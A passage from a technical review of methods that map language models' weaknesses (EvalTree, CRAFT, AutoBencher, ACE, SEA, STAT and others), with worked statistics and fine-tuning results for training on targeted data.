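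The simulation may make EvalTree look better than it is, because each planted weakness was a topic that a phrase could describe, and EvalTree groups questions by the meaning of such phrases. A real model might instead fail on long questions or large numbers, whatever the topic. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *TIDE* that a tree should group questions by the models' results as well as by meaning. In their method, a language model proposes several ways to split a set of questions without seeing how any model did. The program then keeps the split that makes each model's scores most uniform within the groups and the differences between models largest.

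They compared the two approaches on five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using 1,500 questions per benchmark to build the tree and holding out another 1,500. On the reasoning benchmark BBH, held-out scores on the weak nodes that EvalTree selected were 12 to 22 points below average for four of the models and about 4 points below for the fifth, so most of these weaknesses were real. But their severity rankings were unreliable, with correlations between the two halves ranging from −0.87 to 0.42. A developer who gave the most data to the worst node could easily have picked the wrong one. On DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, scores on the weak nodes were at most 3 points below average.

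TIDE's own weak nodes on BBH were 20 to 33 points below average, and the rankings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. These results are much better, though a rank correlation can change a lot with small changes in ranking when a tree has few weak nodes. With four weak nodes, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

Comparisons of models on single nodes need even more caution. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on microeconomic market reasoning and GPT-5.4 scored 83.3%, while GPT-5.4 led on contract law by 88.9% to 77.8%. These percentages would fit groups of 18 questions, so the gaps would be only three answers and two answers.

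### CRAFT: sorting the requirements of an answer

A legal or financial question may need a long answer that meets many requirements, and a developer cannot see from a single score which ones the model missed. Some benchmarks therefore come with rubrics, lists of criteria that a grader marks separately. For a mathematics problem, the criteria might be choosing the right equation, solving it correctly and stating the units. A model that omits the units needs different training from one that chooses the wrong equation.

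*CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) sorts these criteria instead of whole questions. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells training data. They took their questions from *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark with criteria written by experts in law and finance. Its 1,161 questions have 20,443 criteria, or about 18 each. For every pair of question and criterion, a language model describes the ability needed to meet the criterion. One question can therefore appear in many parts of the tree, and criteria from different questions can be grouped together.

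The top two levels of the tree follow PRBench's own domains and subcategories. At the bottom, k-means groups similar descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, combines these groups into broader ones, level by level, until the tree has six levels. To check whether Gemini's proposed categories overlap, a second model can assign a sample of groups to them several times. If the assignments keep changing, Gemini revises the categories.

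The model under test then answers all the questions, and a judge model marks each criterion as passed or failed. A node's score is the share of its criteria that the model passed. The search for weak nodes starts with a strict cutoff, works down from the top of the tree, and covers only nodes with more than 30 criteria. It raises the cutoff in small steps until it has found a chosen number of weak nodes, and it never selects a node above or below one it has already selected.

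Suppose a model passes 70% of the criteria on domestic tax and 20% on cross-border tax, with equal numbers of criteria in each, so it passes 45% on tax overall. The search selects cross-border tax when the cutoff reaches 20%. If the model passed 45% in both, the search would select tax as a whole when the cutoff reached 45%. In fine-tuning experiments, weak nodes chosen this way led to better average scores than nodes chosen from a single level.

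CRAFT's minimum of 30 criteria gives less protection against chance results than EvalTree's test. With 30 independent criteria and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. But criteria applied to the same answer are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a question may fail several at once. If the 30 criteria come from ten answers, three from each, and results within an answer have a correlation of 0.5, they are only as informative as 15 independent criteria, and the standard error rises to about 13 points. CRAFT's search also keeps raising its cutoff until it finds a set number of weak nodes, so it will find that many in almost any model, however good.

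### Errors in the labels

Wrong labels tend to hide weaknesses. Murahari and colleagues found that about 16% of domain labels were wrong. Suppose a model gets 30% of chemistry questions right and 70% of everything else. If 16% of the questions labelled as chemistry belong elsewhere, its measured chemistry score will be 36.4% instead of 30%, so chemistry will still look like a weakness, but a smaller one.

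The labels for single questions seem to be good enough for this purpose. Moayeri and colleagues report that three other models judged 94.1% of GPT-4o's skill labels relevant, and that people judged 95.7% of a smaller sample relevant. The labels were about as good for questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, which matters because the most useful test questions are often ones that the labelling model cannot solve. However, these checks would not reveal a skill that GPT-4o left out.

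The names of larger groups are less reliable. *COMPREHEND* (Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to estimate how much of the information in a node's name applied to the requests beneath it. On 256 user requests, the average was 22.6% for EvalTree and 41.7% for the paper's own method, which builds a tree by pairing similar requests and describing only what each pair has in common.

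Part of this difference comes from the two methods' prompts. EvalTree's prompt specifies a name that covers everything in the group, so much of the name will not apply to any one question. One of its nodes in the simulation with planted weaknesses was "Solving and manipulating algebraic, quadratic, and probability equations". This may be a fair summary of the group, but it is a poor instruction for a teacher model because, if the student struggles only with probability, many of the new problems will cover skills it already has. CRAFT and EvalTree reduce this risk by also giving the teacher some example questions from the node.

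### Weaknesses that come from the grader

Every score in a tree depends on the grader, which in CRAFT is a judge model. If the judge wrongly fails a fifth of the answers that cite the right statute, a true pass rate of 80% will be measured as 64%, and citing statutes may look like a weakness. Adding questions would not fix this, because the judge would make the same mistake on them.

People can cause the same problem. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots and vote for the better one. Zeng and colleagues built a tree from 44,230 requests that users made on the site and ranked 64 models at each node. At a node about ethical and inclusive communication, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, two much weaker models.

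The requests at this node explain the odd ranking. An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of them as toxic, compared with 4.7% across the whole site. GPT-4 and Claude tended to refuse such requests, and voters tended to prefer the models that answered them. When only one of the two answers was toxic, voters chose it 50.9% of the time across the site and 86.8% of the time at this node. The figure for this node may rest on few votes, since 33 out of 38 would give the same percentage. A developer who trusted the map and collected data to close this "gap" in ethical communication would have trained the model to comply with toxic requests.

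### What a question tests and why a model fails it

Even with correct labels and fair grading, a low score may have little to do with the labeled ability, for example because some groups of questions are harder than others. EvalTree applies the same threshold to every node, whereas item response theory estimates difficulty separately. Comparing several models on the same node can rule out hard questions as the explanation if only one model does badly, but if they all do badly, the developer still cannot tell whether the questions are hard or the models share a gap.

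The benchmark also limits what a map can contain. A tree built from PRBench cannot show a weakness in medicine, and a large node in it may not matter to a company's customers. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) therefore looks for gaps in both the benchmarks and the models.

When a question needs several abilities, a weakness in one can look like a weakness in another. Suppose a model reads charts correctly 60% of the time and calculates percentages correctly 95% of the time. On questions that require both, it will get about 57% right. If most of the questions about percentages in a benchmark involve charts, the map will show a weakness in percentages, and the developer may buy thousands of arithmetic problems that the model does not need.

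Moayeri and colleagues tested for this by asking about one step at a time. For example, if one step in a solution was to identify the notes in a picture as B and E, they asked the model only which notes were in the picture. They wrote 20 such questions for each of 60 skills and had each model answer every question five times. If a model's answers to a question contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. Contradictions were more common on skills with low scores (a correlation of −0.675 between accuracy and inconsistency), which suggests that the low scores usually did reflect the named skill. Consistent answers don't show that a model has the skill, because it can give the same wrong answer five times.

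EvalTree's labels describe what a correct solution requires. They do not show where the model went wrong, because the labelling model never sees the failed answer. CRAFT gets closer, because a failed criterion identifies what was missing from the answer, though not why it was missing. A model may fail to cite the controlling statute because it does not know the statute, in which case more legal text might help. It may also not realize that a legal answer should cite one, which examples of complete answers might fix, or it may have run out of space, in which case a higher length limit might help. Gupta and colleagues use the failed criteria to choose training topics without separating these causes. A developer could often separate them by asking the model directly which statute applies. If it answers correctly, it already knows the law, and more legal text is unlikely to fix the problem.

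## Search studies that write new tests to find weaknesses

A program that sorts a benchmark's questions can only reveal weaknesses that those questions test. Even a large benchmark can easily miss rare ones. If one request in 1,000 needs some ability, a random sample of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing none that need it. On average it will contain one, which is far too few for a score. A developer who suspected the weakness could write 100 questions about it. Search methods instead have a language model propose what to test, write the questions, and use the results to choose what to test next.

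### One model examines another

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), a model called the scientist writes tests for a model called the subject. One model can fill both roles. In each round, the scientist is given a random selection of earlier tasks and writes a new family of tasks as a short Python program, with several examples, instructions and a scoring rule. It checks how easily the subject handles the tasks and adjusts their difficulty. The scientist then compares the family with the most similar earlier ones and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts the remaining tasks several times, and an archive records what it consistently solves or fails.

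With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about $0.10 each. One task was to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize them and replace "dog" with "cat", but GPT-4o left "Dog" in place. At the end, about a fifth of the proposed tasks were still new, so the search was far from exhausted.

*AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) searches directly for failures, whereas Automated Capability Discovery searches for variety and finds failures incidentally. *AutoDetect* uses three roles. An Examiner divides a subject such as mathematics into categories and knowledge points. A Questioner writes five questions for each point, ranks them by how badly the tested model did, and uses that ranking to write harder ones. An Assessor reads the failures and suggests knowledge points that the Examiner left out. GPT-4 supplies reference answers and scores the model's answers out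 of ten, and a score of three or less counts as a failure.

By this measure, GPT-3.5-turbo failed 36.1% of the questions and Llama 3 70B failed 21.5%. These figures don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the search steers towards questions they get wrong. Cheng and colleagues also used the questions they found as training data.

### AutoBencher: benchmark writing as optimization

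The hardest questions are not always worth asking. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, therefore write down what a good benchmark should achieve and search for the topic *c* that maximizes

*J*(*c*) = Novelty(*c*) + β₁ Difficulty(*c*) + β₂ Separability(*c*)

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separability is the average distance of the models' scores from their mean. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual scores on the new topic and the scores that a regression predicts from their results on existing benchmarks. A topic is therefore more novel when existing benchmarks are worse at predicting how the models rank on it. The topic must also be salient, which for factual subjects means its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views.

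GPT-4 proposes five topics in each of eight rounds and writes 50 trial questions on each topic. It receives the accuracy on all earlier topics, so it can move from easy topics to harder ones. After the last round, the program picks the topic with the highest *J*, and GPT-4 writes a larger set of questions about it. A run costs about $15.

GPT-4 also gets help that the tested models do not: Wikipedia articles for factual questions, a translation system for other languages and Python libraries for mathematics. Without these, it could not reliably write questions too hard for it to answer itself.

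The best model got 10.3% of questions wrong on existing history tests, 25.7% on topics that GPT-4 proposed without seeing any scores, and 44.0% on topics from the full search. The search also found weaknesses in particular models. Gemini Pro ranked 6th on average on existing economics tests but 16th on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

One Fordism question is about a byproduct of Ford's decision to raise wages, and the reference answer is that workers could afford to become customers. Lower staff turnover would also be a reasonable answer, but a grader might mark it wrong. A model could therefore score low on such a set partly because its answers differ from those in one Wikipedia article.

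### ACE: predicting scores on untested abilities

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) presents ACE, which predicts scores across a whole domain from tests of a few abilities. AutoBencher, by contrast, gives no estimate for topics it does not test. ACE uses active learning, in which a program chooses each new measurement to be as informative as possible.

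OpenAI's o4-mini, as the scientist, divided mathematics into 10 areas and 78 abilities and wrote 8,529 problems, about 109 per ability. An embedding model turned each ability's name, area and description into 512 numbers. A method called t-SNE then reduced these to two coordinates, placing similar abilities close together on a flat map.

The predictive model is a Gaussian process. It assumes that scores vary smoothly across the map, so that a test of one ability is informative about its neighbours. For an untested ability, it gives

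predicted score = *m* + **k**ᵀ(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹(**y** − *m*)

variance = *s*² − **k**ᵀ(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹**k**

Here *m* is the average score expected before testing, *s*² is the variance of scores around it, **y** holds the scores measured so far, σ² is the variance of their noise and **I** is the identity matrix. **K** holds the covariances between tested abilities, and **k** holds those between the untested ability and each tested one. A common choice for the covariance of two abilities at distance *d* is *s*² exp(−*d*²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly the covariance falls as distance grows.

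Suppose *m* is 70%, *s* is 15 points and ℓ is 1, and a model scores 90% on 100 questions about linear equations. For quadratic equations, at a distance of 0.5, the prediction is 86% with a standard deviation of 8 points. For hypothesis testing, at a distance of 2, the prediction is 72% with a standard deviation of 15 points, so the linear equation results add almost no information about it.

Afkanpour and colleagues compared two rules for choosing which ability to test next. ALM, from MacKay (1992), picks the ability with the largest variance. ALC, from Cohn (1996), picks the ability whose result should most reduce the average variance over all untested abilities. ALM can waste tests on isolated abilities, whereas ALC favours abilities with many untested neighbours.

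The study split the 78 abilities equally into a pool to choose from and a set for measuring prediction error. Both rules started from two random abilities. As more abilities were tested, the prediction error for o3-mini fell at a similar rate under both rules, while the uncertainty fell faster under ALC. The study plots error against the number of abilities tested but doesn't state the values. It compares the two rules only with each other, so it doesn't show how many tests either would save over choosing abilities at random.

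The variance formula does not include the measured scores **y**, so with fixed settings both rules would choose the same abilities whatever the model scored. This suits a developer who wants an even map, but finding weaknesses quickly requires a rule that also favors low predicted scores.

### ProEval: learning from other models' failures

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), developed at Google DeepMind, uses a Gaussian process to predict whether a model will fail individual questions, starting from other models' results. It picks the question with the least certain prediction from those the model will probably fail. Gemini 3 Pro can then write new questions that resemble the chosen ones.

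They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions in the style of StrategyQA and GSM8K. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need unstated reasoning steps, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of questions the model failed.

| Source of questions | StrategyQA style | GSM8K style |
|---|---|---|
| Existing, chosen at random | 17.3 | 7.0 |
| Existing, predicted failures | 48.0 | 30.0 |
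| New, no guidance | 30.3 | 7.3 |
| New, modelled on random questions | 22.3 | 6.3 |
| New, modelled on predicted failures | 40.3 | 27.7 |
| New, modelled on predicted failures, with a set topic | 26.0 | 31.3 |

The fourth and fifth rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in the choice of examples, and the guided choice clearly finds more failures. With a set topic, however, guidance did worse on StrategyQA than no guidance, though the unguided questions were much more alike, so their failures were less varied.

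ProEval also measures how much testing can be saved, which ACE does not settle, but it does so for a benchmark's overall error rate rather than a capability map. When estimating Gemini 2.5 Flash's true error rate from 1% of MMLU's law questions, random sampling was off by 6.3 percentage points on average, while ProEval, which also used other models' answers to the same questions, was off by 0.6. When ProEval had no earlier results for either the model or the benchmark and relied on the wording of questions, it beat random sampling on only six of nine datasets.

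### SEA: following errors through Wikipedia

Factual knowledge has too many parts for anyone to list in advance. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) search 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs. Their budget of 20,000 calls to the tested model covers 800 paragraphs at 25 questions per paragraph, or one paragraph in 36,000.

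Their method, stochastic error ascent (SEA), starts with 40 paragraphs from 13 broad categories. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each, including rephrased versions. If the model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the paragraph becomes a "source error". SEA then finds articles whose summaries resemble the source errors, finds similar paragraphs within them, and tests the model on 40 of these paragraphs. It drops a source error if the model's average error rate on the paragraphs found through that source error is below 50%.

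Song and colleagues report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, averaging the ratios for seven models. Across all seven, SEA found 1,779 errors and Automated Capability Discovery found 56, a ratio of about 32. The two counts also measure different things, since SEA counts paragraphs with high error rates and Automated Capability Discovery counts failed tasks. Automated Capability Discovery also discards tasks that resemble earlier ones, while SEA deliberately looks for similar material.

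The comparison with AutoBencher is fairer. On equal numbers of questions, the average error rate was 38% for SEA and 30% for AutoBencher, a difference of 8 percentage points, or the reported 26.7% relative increase. But AutoBencher was designed to favor widely read topics and SEA has no such filter, so some of the extra errors SEA found may concern facts that few users would ask about.

Each error cost $0.006 to find with SEA, $0.054 with AutoBencher and $3.595 with Automated Capability Discovery. SEA was therefore 9 times cheaper per error than AutoBencher and 599 times cheaper than Automated Capability Discovery. The second ratio does not fit the error counts. SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, so with equal spending it would be only 40.7 times cheaper per error. Either the cost figures count errors in a different unit or the spending was unequal.

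### ProbeLLM: from single failures to patterns

A search that only follows earlier errors can spend its whole budget in one corner. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, divide the budget between "Macro" steps, which look for topics unlike those already tested, and "Micro" steps, which vary a single question. The program continues from the earlier question *v* with the highest value of

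failure rate of *v* + β√(ln *N*(*u*)/*N*(*v*))

where *N*(*v*) is the number of times it has already built on *v*, *N*(*u*) is the same count for the question that led to *v*, and β sets how much it favors neglected questions. Suppose that *N*(*u*) is 12 and β is 0.5. A question that led to 6 failures in 10 attempts scores 0.85, and one that led to 1 failure in 2 attempts scores 1.06. The program picks the second, because two attempts say little about its true failure rate.

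ProbeLLM then groups the failures by both the question and a description of the error, so mistakes of the same kind can end up together even if their topics differ. To find where a pattern stops, it compares failures at the edge of a group with the most similar questions the model got right. The result is closer to what a developer needs for choosing data than a list of topics.

### Wrong reference answers

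An apparent failure may be the fault of the test. Several of the studies asked people to check samples of the generated material:

| Method | Checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Capability Discovery | GPT-4o's tasks | 92.2% clear and valid |
| AutoDetect | 150 questions | 98.0% reasonable, 87.3% of reference answers correct |
| AutoBencher | Questions and answers | 95% correct |
| ACE | 180 problems | 95.6% of solutions correct, 99.4% after filtering |
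| SEA | 1,000 questions | 100% of answers matched the source paragraph |
| ProEval | 80 questions | 90% of reference answers correct |

SEA's perfect score comes from the narrowest check. Five students compared each answer with the paragraph GPT-4o had read, a comparison that cannot reveal errors in Wikipedia itself. ACE's filter, a second pass by o4-mini, accepted 159 of the 180 problems, including one with a wrong solution, and rejected 14 correct ones.

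These rates describe all the questions, but developers act on the failures, where bad questions are more common. If a model truly answers 90% of questions correctly and 5% of the reference answers are wrong, the grader could mark up to 4.5% of the questions as failures in addition to the 10% the model really gets wrong. Almost a third of the apparent failures could then be false. With AutoDetect's rate of 12.7% wrong references, false failures could outnumber real ones. For a model that is right only half the time, a 5% error rate would make at most about one in twenty apparent failures false. Checking the reference answers therefore matters more when the model is stronger, especially if those answers will become training data.

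Graders can also be too generous. In Automated Capability Discovery, the automatic judge was slightly more generous than people and agreed with them least on very difficult tasks, so the archive will include some failures recorded as successes.

### Gaps that the proposer shares

A scientist model may never propose tests on topics outside its own knowledge. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to propose well-known topics. Lu and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the subject but used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist. This search found 2,873 new tasks in 46 clusters, compared with 1,330 in 25 clusters when GPT-4o filled both roles. Many of Claude's tasks were more unusual, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientist models.

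Another weakness of ACE is that o4-mini wrote, solved and checked every problem. If o4-mini can't solve a problem, it either discards the problem or keeps a wrong answer, so the map is least reliable where o4-mini is weakest.

Tests can also miss failures when the question writer and the tested model make the same mistake. In ProEval's check, Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong reference answers to eight questions, and on five of them Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer, which counted as correct. Huang, Zeng and colleagues conclude that their failure rates are lower bounds. But eight questions is a small sample, and the argument depends on the question writer being the stronger model. If the tested model were stronger, it would often be right where the reference is wrong, and those correct answers would count as failures. Outside sources reduce both problems. SEA takes its facts from Wikipedia,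 and ProbeLLM's question writer can search the web and run code to check an answer.

### Unlucky scores

Even with perfect questions, a search can single out a topic on which the model scored low by chance, just as EvalTree can single out such a node. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% on each of 40 topics, and a program tests each topic with 50 questions, the number in AutoBencher's trial sets. Each score has a standard error of about 6.5 points. The lowest of the 40 scores would be about 56% on average, and a retest of that topic with new questions would give about 70%.

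Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse when it occurs at the top of a ranking. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measured it on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by repeatedly splitting the tasks into two halves of 250. On average, the system that led on one half scored 1.96 points lower on the other. A statistical correction reduced this gap to 0.18 points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied programs that use 8 to 256 test questions to pick the best of four rewritten instructions. The exaggeration was about as large as expected from random noise in the scores.

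When true accuracy differs between topics, part of a low score is real. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of *s* and the scores have a standard error of *e*, the best estimate moves each score towards the average:

estimate = average + (score − average) × *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²)

If the average is 70%, *s* = 10 and *e* = 6.5, a topic that scores 50% has an estimated true accuracy of 56%. The topic is still a weakness, but its gap below the average is about 30% smaller than in the raw score. A Gaussian process makes this kind of adjustment automatically if its noise setting is right.

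SEA has no such protection. If a model's true error rate on a paragraph is 38%, it has an 11% chance of getting more than half of 25 independent questions wrong, and SEA would then classify the paragraph as a source error. Rephrased questions are not independent, so the real chance is probably higher. SEA then removes the paragraph from the search and does not test it again.

AutoBencher's second, larger set of questions on the topic it selects can serve as a retest. A developer choosing training data could retest several topics this way. Writing 200 new questions on each of the ten worst topics would take 2,000 questions, the same number as in the 40 trial sets used to find them.

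## Fine-tuning experiments on data chosen by measured weakness

A retest can confirm that a weakness is real, but it can't show that training on that weakness works better than training on something else. Almost any new set of mathematics problems may raise a student model's mathematics score, because the student gets more practice, sees a stronger model's solutions and learns the expected answer format. To measure what the map adds, an experimenter has to train a second copy of the student on the same number of examples from the same teacher, written without the map. The map's contribution is the difference between the two trained students' scores, which is usually smaller than the gain over the untrained student. The experimenter still needs the score before training, because both sets of data could lower it, with the targeted data lowering it less.

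*Differences That Matter* (2025) describes a program that looks for weaknesses in image-and-text models and writes one new training example for each original one. The targeted models trained on both the original and the new examples, while the others trained only on the originals. A targeted model with 3 billion parameters beat one with 28 billion on several benchmarks, but it had also trained on up to twice as much data, so the result does not show how much diagnosing weaknesses contributed.

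### The same teacher and the same number of examples

Zeng and colleagues made the equal comparison for EvalTree, whose tree groups questions by the ability they require. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for MATH and the programming model DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B for DS-1000, a benchmark of short data science programs. They split MATH as before, and used 600 DS-1000 problems for the map and 400 for testing. With a threshold of 40%, EvalTree listed nine weaknesses in mathematics and five in programming.

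To make a training example, the program picked one of these weaknesses at random and gave GPT-4o mini its description, along with five questions from that node. GPT-4o mini then wrote a new question and solved it. For the control, GPT-4o mini received a general description of the benchmark and five questions from anywhere in the profiling set. The researchers trained each student on 128 examples and repeated the training with five random seeds.

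On MATH, the targeted student rose from 48.70% to 52.42%, with a standard error of 0.28 points across the seeds. On DS-1000, it rose from 29.20% to 36.90%, with a standard error of 0.34. Zeng and colleagues report that the MATH gain was 2.5 times the gain from generic guidance. This implies that the generic data added about 1.5 points, raising the score to roughly 50.2%. Targeting therefore accounts for about 2.2 points of the 3.7-point gain, or about 22 of the 1,000 test questions.

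The control had a slight handicap because its description named all seven of MATH's subjects except precalculus. However, the targeted data also did slightly better than real questions drawn at random from the profiling set, which should match the test more closely than invented ones.

How the tree groups the questions can also matter. The researchers built a second version with a clustering algorithm that always splits a group in two. Training on data chosen with this tree worked about as well on MATH (52.88%), but on DS-1000 the score was 33.36%, a gain of 4.2 points instead of 7.7.

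### Training on the skills missing from an answer

In *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025), the teacher model first reads the student's failed answers, whereas EvalTree's teacher never sees what the student wrote. The three-stage method, STAT, is meant for students that have already trained on MATH's own training questions and gain little from seeing them again. The students were Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B, and the teacher was GPT-4o mini. The researchers used 1,000 of MATH's 5,000 test questions to diagnose the students and kept the other 4,000 for the final test.

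1. **Find the difficult questions.** A reward model, trained to judge mathematical reasoning, scores each step of the student's solution between 0 and 1. A question counts as difficult if the last step or the average scores 0.85 or less, or if any earlier step scores 0.7 or less. This stage needs no answer key. In a check on another small model, about 30% of the flagged questions had correct final answers, some of them reached by faulty steps.

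2. **Name the missing skills.** The teacher reads each flagged solution and picks the skills that the student failed to use from a list of 128, such as modular arithmetic or solving equations. It usually names two or three.

3. **Build the training set.** One variant, STAT-Sel, picks five questions from MATH's training set for every missing skill. A skill missing from 60 solutions therefore gets ten times the weight of a skill missing from six. The other, STAT-Syn, gives the teacher three such questions and has it write two new ones that emphasize the skill. The teacher solves each new question three times, and the program keeps the question only if at least two of the answers agree.

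Both variants produce about 4,000 questions with 9,500 solutions. The researchers compared them with several other sets of the same size. The closest match to STAT-Sel starts from the same difficult questions and also picks about 4,000 from the training set, but it picks questions that an embedding model rates as similar to the difficult ones. Here are the results for Llama-3.2-3B, in percent:

| Training data | MATH | Average of nine tests | MATH after reinforcement learning |
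|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 30.5 | 45.4 |
| Original training set (7,500 solutions) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 46.4 |
| Same questions, solutions rewritten by the teacher | 45.2 | 31.7 | 47.4 |
| Hardest questions only | 45.6 | 33.3 | 49.4 |
| Selected by similarity | 46.0 | 32.8 | 50.4 |
| New, modelled on similar questions | 48.8 | 33.0 | 49.7 |
| Selected by missing skill (STAT-Sel) | 51.5 | 36.5 | 52.2 |
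| New, written for missing skills (STAT-Syn) | 50.2 | 37.2 | 51.0 |

STAT-Sel beat selection by similarity by 5.5 points on MATH, although both methods chose from the same questions and used the same teacher's solutions. The lead was 5.0 points for Llama-3.2-1B but 0.9 for Qwen2.5-3B. With 4,000 test questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the result for Qwen could be due to chance.

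He and colleagues give a single score for each method and don't report how much scores varied across training runs. A side experiment suggests that chance differences between training runs were not large. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small model, on the data from each of 15 settings of the first stage's two cutoffs. Its MATH scores ranged only from 55.1% to 56.4%, even though the training data differed each time. They also chose each method's learning rate by its accuracy on MATH, which may have raised all the scores a little, but probably by much less than 5.5 points.

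The average over nine tests is less reliable because it includes two years of AIME, which have only 30 problems each. One problem is therefore worth 3.3 points on its test, and it counts as solved if any of 64 attempts is right. Five AIME problems account for almost a third of STAT-Sel's gain in the average. AIME scores can also jump without any targeting. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on the teacher's rewritten solutions solved ten AIME 2025 problems, up from four. STAT-Sel keeps its advantage when AIME is excluded, raising the average from 32.1% to 37.4%, while selection by similarity raises it to 34.6%.

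### Why basic algebra was among the missing skills

The students most often lacked skills in solving equations, manipulating expressions and basic arithmetic. This is surprising in models that had trained heavily on competition mathematics, but problems on many topics end in some algebra. In one example, a student had to find the constant *k* in the equation of an ellipse. It handled the geometry and reached √(*k* − 1)/√*k* = 1/√*k*, which gives *k* = 2, but then concluded that the equation holds for every *k*.

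After such a failure, selection by similarity adds more questions about ellipses, which the student already understands, while STAT-Syn adds an equation to solve. A map that sorts questions only by topic could lead to the same mistake as selection by similarity, because it would record the failure under geometry.

STAT also counts failures, whereas EvalTree compares success rates, so the two can prioritize different skills. Suppose a student gets the algebra wrong in 10% of the 1,000 questions that need it, and gets complex numbers wrong in 60% of the 50 questions that need them. A map of success rates would put complex numbers first. STAT would count 100 failures in algebra and 30 in complex numbers, so algebra would get more data. This follows the same logic as Ng's ceiling on the gain from fixing one kind of error.

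Frequency is only part of the explanation, however. The skills the students most often lacked were not the most common ones in MATH's training questions, so more data in the original mix would not have supplied those skills in the right proportions.

The teacher's labels are rough. When GPT-4o mini checked its own list of missing skills, it judged 70% of them correct, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with only 43%. Since training on these labels still worked, the overall pattern of missing skills may matter more than the label on any single answer. If so, a cheaper diagnosis might work nearly as well.

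In *AutoSFT* (2026), the program also checks the training pool before choosing targets and skips abilities that the pool already covers well. It can still target a high-scoring ability if the pool lacks a particular combination of requirements. Most abilities that received new examples improved. The evidence is strongest for gains in following rules about repetition, word counts and commas.

### What reinforcement learning added

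After fine-tuning, He and colleagues trained every student further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each problem several times and learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts. For Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO after either variant of STAT raised the nine-test average by about 4 points but the MATH score by less than a point. GRPO alone reached 45.4% on MATH, compared with 51.5% for STAT-Sel alone.

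The researchers conclude that the two methods complement each other, and the higher averages support this. But reinforcement learning also helped the competing students. The student trained on similar questions gained 4.4 points on MATH, so STAT-Sel's lead over it shrank from 5.5 points to 1.8. For Llama-3.2-1B, the lead shrank from 5.0 points to 2.0.

With Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning alone raised the MATH score from 55.8% to 61.6%. Adding STAT-Sel beforehand brought the final score to 62.8%, and adding STAT-Syn brought it to 61.8%. On the nine-test average, the gains over reinforcement learning alone were larger, at 2.0 points for STAT-Sel and 2.4 for STAT-Syn. For a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning anyway, targeted fine-tuning may add much less than it appears to before that stage.

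### Mixed results in law and finance

The EvalTree and STAT experiments used questions from the same benchmark to build the capability map and to measure the main result. Gupta and colleagues gave their method, CRAFT, a harder test. CRAFT builds its tree from the criteria for grading long answers in law and finance, but they tested the trained students on seven legal and six financial benchmarks that were not used in the diagnosis. These benchmarks require short answers, such as an option letter, a number or a category.

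For each weak node, a model wrote 40 questions from the node's description, some examples and the descriptions of neighbouring nodes. A teacher then answered them. The researchers compared CRAFT with EvalTree and with questions based on random examples from the same domain. Each method had a budget of about 1,000 training examples, and the teacher and training settings were the same. The table shows average scores after training, in percent:

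| Student | Domain | Untargeted | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Finance | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Finance | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Finance | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Finance | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Law | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Law | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Law | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Law | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |

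CRAFT had the highest average in seven of the eight rows. Its lead over untargeted data was 8.4 points for Qwen3-4B in finance, but no more than 1.4 points in either domain for Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B. EvalTree scored only 0.7 points higher than untargeted data on average, and scored lower in three rows. This may be because a rival team implemented EvalTree here, but possibly also because its advantage on MATH depended on testing with the same benchmark used to build the map.

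Some large losses don't show in the averages. On FinanceBench, which has questions about company filings, Qwen3-8B scored 12.7% after training on CRAFT's data, compared with 21.8% after training on untargeted data and 21.0% on EvalTree's. On TAT-QA, which requires calculations from tables and text, it scored 12.3 points lower than the model trained on untargeted data. It made up for these losses by more accurately classifying the sentiment of financial posts, the stance of central bank statements, and environmental and social topics.

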